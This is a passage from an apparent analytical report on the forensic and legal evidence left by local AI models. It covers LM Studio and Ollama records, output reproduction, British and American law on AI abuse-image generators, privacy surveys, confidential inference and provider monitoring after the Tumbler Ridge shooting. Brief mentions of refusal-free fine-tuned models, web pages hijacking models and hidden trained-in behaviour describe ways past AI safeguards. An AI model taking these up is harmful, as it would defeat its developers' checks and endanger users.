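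The times in a local history are precise but not necessarily accurate. LM Studio names each session file after its start time, to the millisecond, but takes that time from the computer's own clock, which may be wrong. The times in OpenAI's records come from clocks the user doesn't control. An examiner can check the local times against browser history, operating system event logs or network records. Without such a check, a prosecutor should be cautious about using local times to prove that a prompt came ten minutes before a crime.

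Local evidence is usually weakest at showing who used the model, though Murtuza found some records that can help. LM Studio can store login credentials for its own model-sharing service and for outside ones such as Hugging Face, and these may lead investigators to a named account. Its server logs also record the network addresses of other devices that used the model. This can help a defendant whose flatmate was sending prompts from a phone to the model on the defendant's desktop, because the desktop's records then do not show what the defendant asked.

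### What a model and its settings show about purpose

An examiner who finds no conversation may still find the model. Local models commonly come in a format called GGUF, and each file describes the model's design, its size and how much text it can handle at once. LM Studio's folders preserve the name of the publisher on Hugging Face even if the user renames the file. Ollama keeps a list of hashes that identifies the exact version. Some of LM Studio's descriptive files can remain after the user deletes the model, so they may show that the user once had it.

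Identifying a popular general-purpose model reveals almost nothing about why someone wanted it, because the same file can be used to write a phishing email, a wedding speech or a spreadsheet formula. Having the model is therefore very weak evidence of wrongdoing. Identifying it may still help to rule things out, since a model that only produces text did not draw a picture.

Murtuza also suggests that the choice of program can indicate a suspect's technical sophistication and awareness of how to resist an investigation. It is reasonable to infer technical sophistication, but usually a mistake to infer awareness of how to resist an investigation, because programmers choose llama.cpp for ordinary reasons, such as speed or wanting to build something with it.

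A specialised model is better evidence than a general-purpose one. Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. They often save the result as an adapter, a small file that modifies the original model's behaviour. An adapter trained on one company's invoices is hard to explain if its owner has never worked there and somebody has been sending that company's customers fake bills. Any training examples on the disk would be even better evidence, because they show what the person who trained the adapter was aiming for. If the suspect only downloaded the adapter, its value as evidence depends largely on how its publisher described it and whether the suspect ever loaded it.

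Some adapted models will answer requests that the original would refuse. People may download one for criminal purposes, but they also do so to write violent fiction, to study computer security, or because they are tired of refusals to harmless questions. Prosecutors who want to treat such a model as a sign of criminal intent would normally need the prompts to show what the user wanted it for.

The most informative setting is usually the system prompt, a standing instruction that the program gives the model before the user types anything. Suppose an examiner finds one that tells the model to write as a bank's fraud department and press the reader to act within the hour. Someone saved it for repeated use, which shows planning in a way that a single question doesn't. But a company that trains staff to recognise scams might save the same instruction. If a list of email addresses is stored next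 to it, the examiner could probably use the list to tell which purpose the instruction served.

An examiner also has to establish who wrote the system prompt, because LM Studio lets users download other people's settings. It stores those separately from the ones users create. It also keeps drafts the user never saved. A draft may be an idea the user tried and rejected, so a jury should not treat it as a finished plan. Other settings, such as how much of the work the graphics card does, are not evidence of motive.

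### Reproducing an output

Investigators sometimes want to trace AI output to a particular machine. They might have a threatening letter, for example, and a suspect's laptop with a model on it but no saved chats. An obvious test is to give the model a likely prompt and see whether it writes the same letter.

The test is possible in principle because a language model's calculations are fixed. Given the text so far, the model assigns a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program turns the scores into probabilities and picks one at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours the highest scores. If a token's score is z, its probability is

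p = e^(z/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(z/T) over all the tokens)

If the only two candidates are "today", with a score of 2, and "soon", with a score of 1, then "today" has a probability of about 73 percent at a temperature of 1 and about 88 percent at 0.5.

The random choice comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series of "random" numbers. If the next number is 0.80, the program picks "today" at temperature 0.5, because 0.80 falls within the first 88 percent of the range, but it picks "soon" at temperature 1. The examiner therefore needs the model, the prompt, all the earlier messages in the conversation, the temperature, the seed and any other settings that affect the choice.

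A suspect's computer will rarely hold everything needed to reproduce a reply. Murtuza reports that LM Studio saves the system prompt and the temperature, among other settings, but he does not mention a seed. Programs usually pick a new seed for each reply unless the user fixes one. Ollama's history file does not contain the model's replies, so an examiner could replay the first prompt of a session but could not replay later prompts in their original context.

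Rounding can prevent exact reproduction even when the examiner has everything. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round this to 1,010. A graphics card may add numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, and a new version of the program may also change the order.

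Such differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, one can change which token the program picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice, so two replies may match for three paragraphs and then diverge completely. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice but not the rounding. The examiner has the best chance of reproducing a reply by using the suspect's own computer, or an identical one, with the same version of the program.

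A failure to reproduce the letter is therefore weak evidence that the laptop did not produce it. An exact match over several hundred words would be strong evidence that somebody used that model with that prompt and those settings. It would not show whose computer they used, because anyone can download the same model. To connect the letter to the suspect, prosecutors would need something unique to the laptop, such as an adapter that nobody else had.

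An examiner can also test a text without the seed, by measuring how probable each token is under the suspect's model and under other models. If the text is far more probable under one model, that model is a better candidate for the source. But the examiner still has to guess the prompt, and closely related models may give similar results. Before a court relied on this method, someone would need to measure how often it identifies the wrong model.

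Rerunning a prompt can mislead a jury if lawyers use the new output in place of a missing response. Suppose prosecutors have only the defendant's Ollama prompts and rerun them on the same model in court. They will get examples of what the model might have produced for the defendant. Those examples may show that the model generally gives the right answer, but they don't show what the defendant read.

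Local models are in one respect easier to test than hosted ones. The file on a seized laptop stays the same for years, whereas OpenAI can change or withdraw a hosted model, and an outside expert can't download a copy to check. But experts have less need to rerun a hosted conversation, because the company's log normally includes the replies.

### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

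A model file usually matters as evidence of another crime, but in Britain, Parliament has decided that possessing certain models should itself be a crime.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image generator. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act defines a generator as a "thing" made or adapted for use in creating such images or making them easier to create. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition seems to cover a small adapter file as well as a complete model.

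The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains why ministers wanted the offence. British law already made it illegal to create, possess or distribute AI-generated abuse images, but not to possess a model fine-tuned to make them. Offenders were training such models on existing abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and selling them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes this material, had discovered a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

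According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models offenders misuse. The wording of the Act supports this, since nobody makes an ordinary image model for the purpose of producing illegal images. The difficult cases will involve adaptations with more than one use. If an adapter lets a model draw nude adults and its owner uses it to make illegal images, the images are clearly criminal, but whether the adapter itself is a generator would depend on what its maker adapted it to do. The adapter's name, the publisher's description and any surviving training images would be relevant evidence.

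The prosecution does not have to show that the person who possessed a generator ever used it. The Act gives the accused several defences. One is to prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was. Another is to prove that someone sent it to them unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The first defence could matter to hobbyists who download hundreds of adapters with obscure names.

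Another defence protects anyone who acts to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Forensic examiners will need it, because running a model is the most direct way to show what it does. The Act also lets a minister authorise organisations to possess generators for testing.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but this offence did not take effect then. The law firm DWF noted in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only some provisions began on 29 June. In late August, the official text still marked section 72 as not in force. Ministers had made further regulations by 6 November, according to the Act's official contents page, so that may have changed. Until the offence begins, British prosecutors can use such a model as evidence about illegal images, but they can't charge someone under section 72 for having it.

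A related provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate pictures. Unlike section 72, it does not criminalise possession.

### *Anderegg* and private possession in the United States

American law has moved in nearly the opposite direction on privately held images. Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, was charged in 2024 over images made with Stable Diffusion. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not prosecute him for possessing them in his own home.

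According to the opinion in law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government alleges that Anderegg installed the model on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitalia, and used text prompts to make realistic sexual images of children who do not exist. The Independent reported that, according to a court filing, his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them abuse material.

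The model ran on Anderegg's own machine, so no AI company had a log of his prompts. The police say they found him because he sent images to a minor on Instagram and explained in the messages how he had made them. Instagram's parent company, Meta, reported the account in October 2023. Investigators then identified him and searched his home under a warrant.

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing, and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring obscene material to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, and lost on 25 August 2026.

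The decision depends on three Supreme Court cases. The First Amendment does not normally protect obscenity, a narrow legal category of sexual material, but in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Court held that a state could not punish someone merely for possessing it at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban home possession of sexual images of real children, because the ban protects the victims and helps to destroy the market for abusing them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child and were not necessarily obscene.

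The government said Anderegg's images were obscene but conceded that they depicted no actual child. It charged him under a 2003 law that Congress wrote after the *Free Speech Coalition* decision and limited to obscene material.

The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines. Judge Lee replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* concerned only images of adults, but Lee read the decision as depending on the films being in the home, not on what they showed.

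The government's remaining arguments were that offenders could use the images to groom victims, that the images might make abuse seem normal, and that banning them would shrink the market for images of real children. It also argued that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a child in an image is real. Lee found that the Supreme Court had rejected each argument in 2002 and that an appeals court had no power to revisit them. The argument about proof has become much stronger since 2002, because people now struggle to tell the fakes from photographs. Lee plainly had doubts about the result, and in a separate opinion joined by Judge Kolar, he invited the Supreme Court to give more guidance.

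Despite the ruling, Anderegg still faces charges of production, distribution and transfer. Anyone who makes an image with a local model has produced it, so prosecutors can often charge production where they can't charge possession. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the right in *Stanley* also covers making an image at home for private use. Someone who gets such images from another person can be charged with receiving them. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (Counsel Stack), the Eighth Circuit in 2025 upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images and held that it didn't matter that the children were fictional.

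*Anderegg* also has no effect on whether police may search a laptop, because it concerns what the government may punish. Images that a person may lawfully keep at home can still be evidence that he distributed others.

The decision binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It appears to remain in force. Gullon-Scott discussed it as current law in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (November 2026) and argued that its constitutional reasoning has no real counterpart in the United Kingdom. British law treats a realistic computer-made image much like a photograph and has no exception for a person's own home.

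The separate opinion also raises an argument that concerns the model file more than the images. If demand for generated images encourages people to collect real abuse images for training, the concern for victims in *Osborne* might apply after all. Researchers have found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset that developers used to train image models. The argument would be strongest against a model that someone had deliberately fine-tuned on such images, the kind the British offence is aimed at. The government did not make the argument in *Anderegg*, and Lee wrote that the record was too thin to assess it.

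## Usage data and surveys: whether legal exposure moves people to local models

Some commentators expect rulings like *Heppner* to change how people use AI. The hypothesis is that people who learn that conversations with a hosted chatbot can end up in court will tell chatbots less, switch to a more private service, or run a model on their own computer. A cryptocurrency newsletter, Blockworks' *Your chatbot keeps receipts*, offers local models as one answer to *Heppner*, but its writer doubts there is much of a market for private AI.

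There is fair evidence that reminders of surveillance make people slightly more guarded online, but very little evidence that fear of legal exposure has led many of them to switch to local models.

### What chatbot users know

Most people apparently don't know about the legal exposure, so it can't change their behaviour. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, only 25 percent knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats, and 43 percent knew none of the six facts listed about how companies store, review and disclose conversations. Among those who used AI, 32 percent had told a chatbot something they had kept from friends, family, colleagues or a doctor.

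An earlier survey of 1,000 people found more awareness, though about half still did not know that a court could subpoena their chats, according to Kolmogorov's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution*, written for the law firm that ran the survey. The two surveys may have worded the question differently. Asking about subpoenas is also a poor test of awareness, because OpenAI requires a warrant before it gives police the content of a chat.

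Both organisations had a commercial interest, since DuckDuckGo runs a private chatbot service and a law firm competes with chatbots for clients. According to Kolmogorov, 67 percent of users think their chats should have the same privilege as a talk with a lawyer. Kolmogorov treats this as a misconception, but users may want the privilege without believing it exists. KEYT, a television station that carried the results, reported that users quickly return to human lawyers once they understand the risk. If true, this is evidence that users switch to lawyers, not to local models.

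Many users already suspect that their chats aren't private. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82 percent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents doubted that their own conversations would stay private. Even so, 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35 percent their finances and 13 percent legal questions.

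The same survey included an experiment that bears on fear of the government. Each person judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT history. The recipients included a hospital, a technology company and a government agency, and the purposes included advertising and fighting terrorism. Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect on how appropriate or worrying people found the disclosure. Their judgments depended instead on whether they had consented and whether their identity had been removed from the data. If people particularly feared the state, they should have judged disclosure to the government agency more harshly. However, none of the scenarios involved a criminal case against the person reading it.

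### Whether people say less when they feel watched

There is little direct evidence about chatbots. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten participants completed tasks with a chatbot, and eight showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information. When the researchers added a panel that flagged sensitive details in each message, everyone noticed the flagged details and some began removing details by hand. Participants made little effort to protect details the panel had missed. Inattention seems to explain much of the gap between what people say about privacy and what they type.

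*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who shared a chatbot account and could see each other's histories. Some softened their wording or left out sensitive details because another user might look. This probably overstates the effect of a possible warrant, because a prosecutor is a much less immediate audience than someone who shares the account.

The best causal evidence concerns internet use in general. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users a news article on a sensitive subject every three days for six weeks. Each time, they randomized whether the article mentioned the tracking of personal data. For instance, one version of an article about American abortion bans discussed women deleting period-tracking apps. Reading about tracking lowered people's comfort with sharing an opinion by 0.17 points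 on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the subject fell by 13 percent, and the odds that they would disclose something personal about it fell by 23 percent.

These effects are small, and they may not last. People who saw more articles about tracking over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than people who saw fewer. The researchers also mostly measured comfort, which is easier to change than behaviour.

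### What happened after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies under its PRISM programme. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used the sudden publicity as a natural experiment, comparing Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the news. According to Festic and colleagues, a later version covered 41 countries and found significantly fewer searches for terms that might embarrass people or get them into trouble with the government.

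Penney (2016) looked at Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb", and counted their views over 32 months. Average monthly views fell by about 19 percent after June 2013. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual decline, Penney fitted this equation:

views = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d × (months since the disclosures)

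Here b is the existing trend, c is the immediate jump or drop, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. The estimate of c was a drop of about 30 percent, or just under 25 percent when Penney excluded the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during two wars in Gaza.

The immediate drop therefore remains after that correction, but the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. With the Hamas article included, the trend did not change significantly. Without it, the trend went from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. Penney compared the results with other groups of Wikipedia articles but could not have a true control group, because the news reached everyone at once.

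Other studies measured whether people changed services. *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations* (Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo, 2020) found a clear increase in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, starting in June 2013. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) found much less change in the United States. Searches about PRISM rose far less than searches about the birth of Prince George. Use of Tor rose by at most 10 percent, and only in the third to fifth weeks after the news. Anonymox, a browser add-on for anonymous browsing, more than doubled its users during 2013, to over 200,000, but Preibusch found no significant spike from the disclosures after allowing for that trend.

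These findings are compatible because DuckDuckGo is free and works much like Google, so even mild concern might make someone try it, while Tor takes more effort and makes browsing less convenient. A local model is much closer to Tor in effort and convenience, and the 2013 evidence gives little reason to expect ordinary users to adopt one after reading about a court case.

### How many people run models locally

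Chatbot use has not fallen overall. About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 people. Pew changed the wording of its question between the two surveys, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. The interviews also began a week after Judge Rakoff announced his decision in *Heppner*, which was too early for the survey to show much reaction to it.

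Local use is growing too, but the figures for it also include other uses. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Their total downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on many home computers.

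A "download" in these figures is any request for a model's files. A company whose automated tests fetch the same model a thousand times adds a thousand downloads, while a company that fetches a model once and gives 10,000 employees access to it adds one. Lambert and Brand warn that automated requests particularly inflate the figures for small models, which matter most here. Open-weight models also don't have to run locally, since many companies host them and charge for access.

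Figures for the programs that run local models come closer to measuring local use. Ollama had 8.9 million monthly users in July 2026, twice as many as in January, according to Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026). That is about 1 percent of the number who use ChatGPT each week. The count leaves out people who use only LM Studio or llama.cpp, and includes some who aren't running anything locally, because Ollama (2026) offers larger models in its own cloud. The company describes its users as developers, whose habits are a poor guide to everyone else's.

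Surveys of developers can also mislead through their use of the word "local". JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90 percent used AI coding agents at work every week, counting both "local agents" and cloud agents. A local agent here is a program on the developer's computer, but it may still send every prompt to a hosted model, as Claude Code normally does.

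None of these sources asks people whether they run a model at home and why.

### Other reasons to run a model locally

Someone who already owns a suitable computer can run a local model without paying for each prompt, which matters if a program sends thousands of them a day. The model also works offline, and the company that made it can't withdraw it. Developers can fine-tune it or build it into a product. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* describes Ollama as betting that developers will want to own the models they use.

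Organisations often have secrets to protect from competitors, hackers or the public. Tran and colleagues cite research on medical organisations, newsrooms and fact-checkers that adopted open models partly to avoid exposing patients' data or their own. Murtuza likewise says that people choose offline tools for privacy and confidentiality even though the models are weaker, but does not measure how many do. A hospital that keeps patient records away from OpenAI for privacy may not be thinking about search warrants.

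Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is among the best-known advocates of local AI. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, he wrote that he was "deeply scared" that people were coming to accept "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI". Police and courts are not among the six dangers he listed as ones he wanted to reduce, which include companies using or selling his data, hostile web pages taking control of a model, and hidden behaviour that a developer has trained into it.

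### What local use costs

Buterin is also frank about what his setup can't do. Memory is the main constraint. The memory needed to store a model's parameters, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used for each one, divided by eight. At four bits each, 35 billion parameters need about 17.5 gigabytes and 122 billion need about 61. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, would need about 336 gigabytes.

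One of Buterin's laptops had a top-end Nvidia graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It ran a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens a second but could not run the 122-billion-parameter version. Two machines with 128 gigabytes could run the larger model at 18 and 22 tokens a second, but he finds anything below 50 too annoying to use. He also had to write some of his own software, and he changed his operating system.

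The smaller Qwen model wrote a working game of Snake on its first attempt, but it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometres instead of 2,768. It also failed repeatedly at a difficult cryptographic programming task, which Claude solved the first time when Buterin eventually sent it there. He concludes that laptops can already handle transcription, summaries, translation and proofreading, but that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for much of the work he cares about.

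This is one enthusiast's trial of one family of models, and both local and hosted models have improved since April. It is good evidence that a gap existed, but a poor guide to the gap's current size. Comparing the best hosted and open-weight models would also understate the gap, because the largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer.

But small local models may be good enough for the questions that have mattered in criminal cases. A small model can probably answer whether sleeping pills and alcohol are a dangerous combination, or whether a smoker is responsible for a fire. Someone could keep using ChatGPT for work and ask a model on their phone only the incriminating questions. This would greatly affect an investigation but barely change the usage figures.

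Even Buterin, who is strongly committed to local AI, gave his hardest problem to a company's server. For people who can't afford a powerful laptop, he suggests buying a computer with friends and connecting to it remotely. That would be cheaper, but the police could seize everyone's saved conversations from whoever keeps the machine.

### Options between hosted and local

Most people who want more privacy have easier options than running a local model. The simplest is to use temporary chats or delete old ones, which helps once the retention period has passed, unless a preservation order has extended it. Zero-retention agreements give more protection, but companies offer them to organisations, not personal account holders, and the organisation may keep its own copy of the prompts.

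DuckDuckGo instead offers anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others through Duck.ai, and promises not to store users' chats in a profile. The model's operator still has to process each prompt, so one that contains the user's name and address isn't anonymous.

Confidential inference tries to keep the words themselves from the operator. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to OpenAI, but OpenAI's computers then decrypt it to run the model. With confidential inference, decryption happens only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A typical exchange works like this:

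1. The server's hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running.
2. The user's device checks the signature and compares the program with a version that outsiders have been able to inspect.
3. The device and the protected environment agree on a temporary key.
4. The device encrypts the prompt with that key. The protected environment decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the reply.

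Large models run mainly on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those too. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype that combined a protected AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 graphics chip in its confidential mode and encrypted everything that passed between them. Apple introduced a service of this general kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google announced another, Private AI Compute, in 2025.

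The user still has to trust the hardware and the program. Buterin warns that researchers break trusted execution environments "all the time", and that the protection is only worth having if the user's own device checks the attestation. The attestation only shows which program is running, so someone must also read that program and confirm that it doesn't save prompts. Mathematical methods that let a server compute on encrypted text without decrypting it are still far too slow for large models.

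With a warrant, investigators could still get a customer's name, payment details and IP address from a provider of confidential inference, along with the times and sizes of messages, if the provider keeps them. These records might show that a suspect was using an AI system ten minutes after a fire started, but the provider should have no readable text to hand over. If it stores an encrypted history that only the user's device can unlock, investigators would need the device, and the question would again be whether a court can make the user unlock it.

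Prosecutors might instead ask a court to make the provider run a different program that records a suspect's prompts. American law is unsettled on whether a court can order this. The FBI sought a comparable order against Apple in 2016, to get into a locked iPhone, and dropped the case after opening the phone another way. An altered program would produce a different attestation, so a device set to check attestations would not connect. That safeguard is weaker if the provider also supplies the app that does the checking.

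For a law-abiding person worried about data leaks or a civil lawsuit, confidential inference may be a better choice than a local model because it offers much of the privacy with a more capable model and no need for an expensive computer. As more companies offer it, people who learn about legal exposure will have less reason to move to local models.

### Whether the courts caused any of the growth

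Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 in February 2026 is a far more likely explanation for the rise in Qwen downloads than the *Heppner* decision, which came in the same month. Lambert and Brand recorded 87.5 million downloads of Qwen models in December 2025 and 153.6 million in February. Ollama's growth since January is also hard to attribute to legal exposure. Buterin dates the shift from chatbots to agents, which work through long tasks on their own, to around the start of 2026, and people who run agents have a strong reason to want a model they don't have to pay for at every step.

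A better test would compare daily downloads of local AI programs in the United States and elsewhere just before and after a prominent American ruling. The ruling should matter most to Americans, whereas new model releases reach every country at once. Researchers could also ask new users why they switched, ideally without mentioning privacy first. Nobody appears to have published either kind of study.

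On present evidence, legal exposure plausibly makes people say slightly less to chatbots, by analogy with the Swiss experiment and the Wikipedia data. It also plausibly moves some people to more private services when switching is free and easy. But it is a weak explanation for the growth of local models, because most users don't know about the exposure, many who distrust the companies confide in chatbots anyway, and cost, control and better open-weight models explain the growth at least as well.

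These averages are a poor guide to the people investigators care about most. A few thousand users with something serious to hide could move to local models without noticeably changing any of these figures, and those who avoided detection would be missing from the case files too.

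## Provider monitoring records: what oversight loses when use moves to local models

OpenAI and Anthropic scan conversations for signs of misuse without waiting for a warrant, and they close accounts and sometimes report users to the police. None of this can happen with a local model. How much that matters depends on how well the monitoring works. The most telling evidence comes from a school shooting in Canada, where OpenAI had noticed the killer eight months earlier.

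### How a hosted provider watches its users

OpenAI uses software for the first round of checks, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The software includes classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories, and hash matching, which can compare an uploaded image with known illegal ones. When the software flags a conversation, trained staff review it along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or send the case for deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

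Most cases that lead to action go no further than a ban. Anthropic publishes its totals every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Child-abuse reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 items |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 items |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

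Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in six months, but that doesn't mean it found eight times as many dangerous people. In its figures for early 2025, Anthropic described bans only as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By the end of that year, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The total can therefore include people who signed up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve as well as people planning a bombing. The share of appeals that succeeded also grew, from about 3 percent in early 2025 to almost 11 percent in early 2026, and the company does not explain why.

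Some of the growth in child-abuse reports probably comes from broader detection. In early 2025 Anthropic relied on hash matching, which finds only previously catalogued images. It has since added a classifier that looks for new images, which accounted for 2,018 of the reports in early 2026.

OpenAI's main transparency page gives no total for bans, but the company has disclosed that it made over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say which countries' police received them, how many led to arrests or whether the number was rising. Governments sent OpenAI only 146 requests for content in the whole first half of 2026, so the company now seems to make referrals to police more often than it receives police requests for conversations.

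A referral can have severe consequences before anyone has proved anything. OpenAI linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer as an example of its referrals doing good. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only his prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they had the same half of the conversation that an examiner gets from Ollama's history file. The referral may have saved the child, but the public record does not show whether the man meant what he typed.

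Both companies also publish reports on the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-linked spies used Claude while targeting more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. Monitoring by account can also identify the wrong party. In one case, extortionists stole an AI key from one of the companies they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account holder was one of their victims.

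### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but saw no "credible and imminent planning" and told nobody.

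The victims' families give a harsher account, which no court has tested. One complaint alleges that the software had flagged the shooter for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, according to OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The families also allege that OpenAI's leaders kept quiet because a report would have exposed how much violent conversation takes place on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026).

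On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant, and herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account despite the ban. It then gave the police information about both accounts.

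Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and, The Logic reported, threatened to legislate if the company did not change its procedures. O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the automated filters' sensitivity. OpenAI had also relaxed its test for referrals, so staff no longer need a user to mention a target, a method and a time before they can call the police. In the spring, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry".

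O'Leary conceded in the letter that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. O'Leary also wrote that the company had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Before Van Rootselaar attacked the school, OpenAI may therefore have adopted a standard that her account met, without reviewing the accounts it had already closed. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI had agreed to review old cases under the new standard. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

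Fortune (2026) reported that the parents of a badly wounded girl filed the first lawsuit in British Columbia in March. Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco in April. In September, students, teachers, a principal and others who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints in the same court, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The provincial government is also suing.

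OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs out of public view. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused its request on 3 December 2026, CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported. American courts presume that the public may see court records, so the company needed specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. Corley found a "blanket" request especially inappropriate when the press had already described many of the chats. OpenAI had pointed to the Canadian police investigation and to British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. She ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for passages with practical guidance on weapons and explosives.

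Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding a sealing dispute on the arguments in front of her, so her finding is weaker than a ruling that the Act does not apply. But almost no federal judges had addressed the question, and lawyers who want to get around the Act will quote her.

Four days later OpenAI asked for the cases to be dismissed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company argued it has no "special duty to warn" like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court recognised a therapist's duty to protect in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a case in which a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and then killed her. The psychologist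 had told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go.

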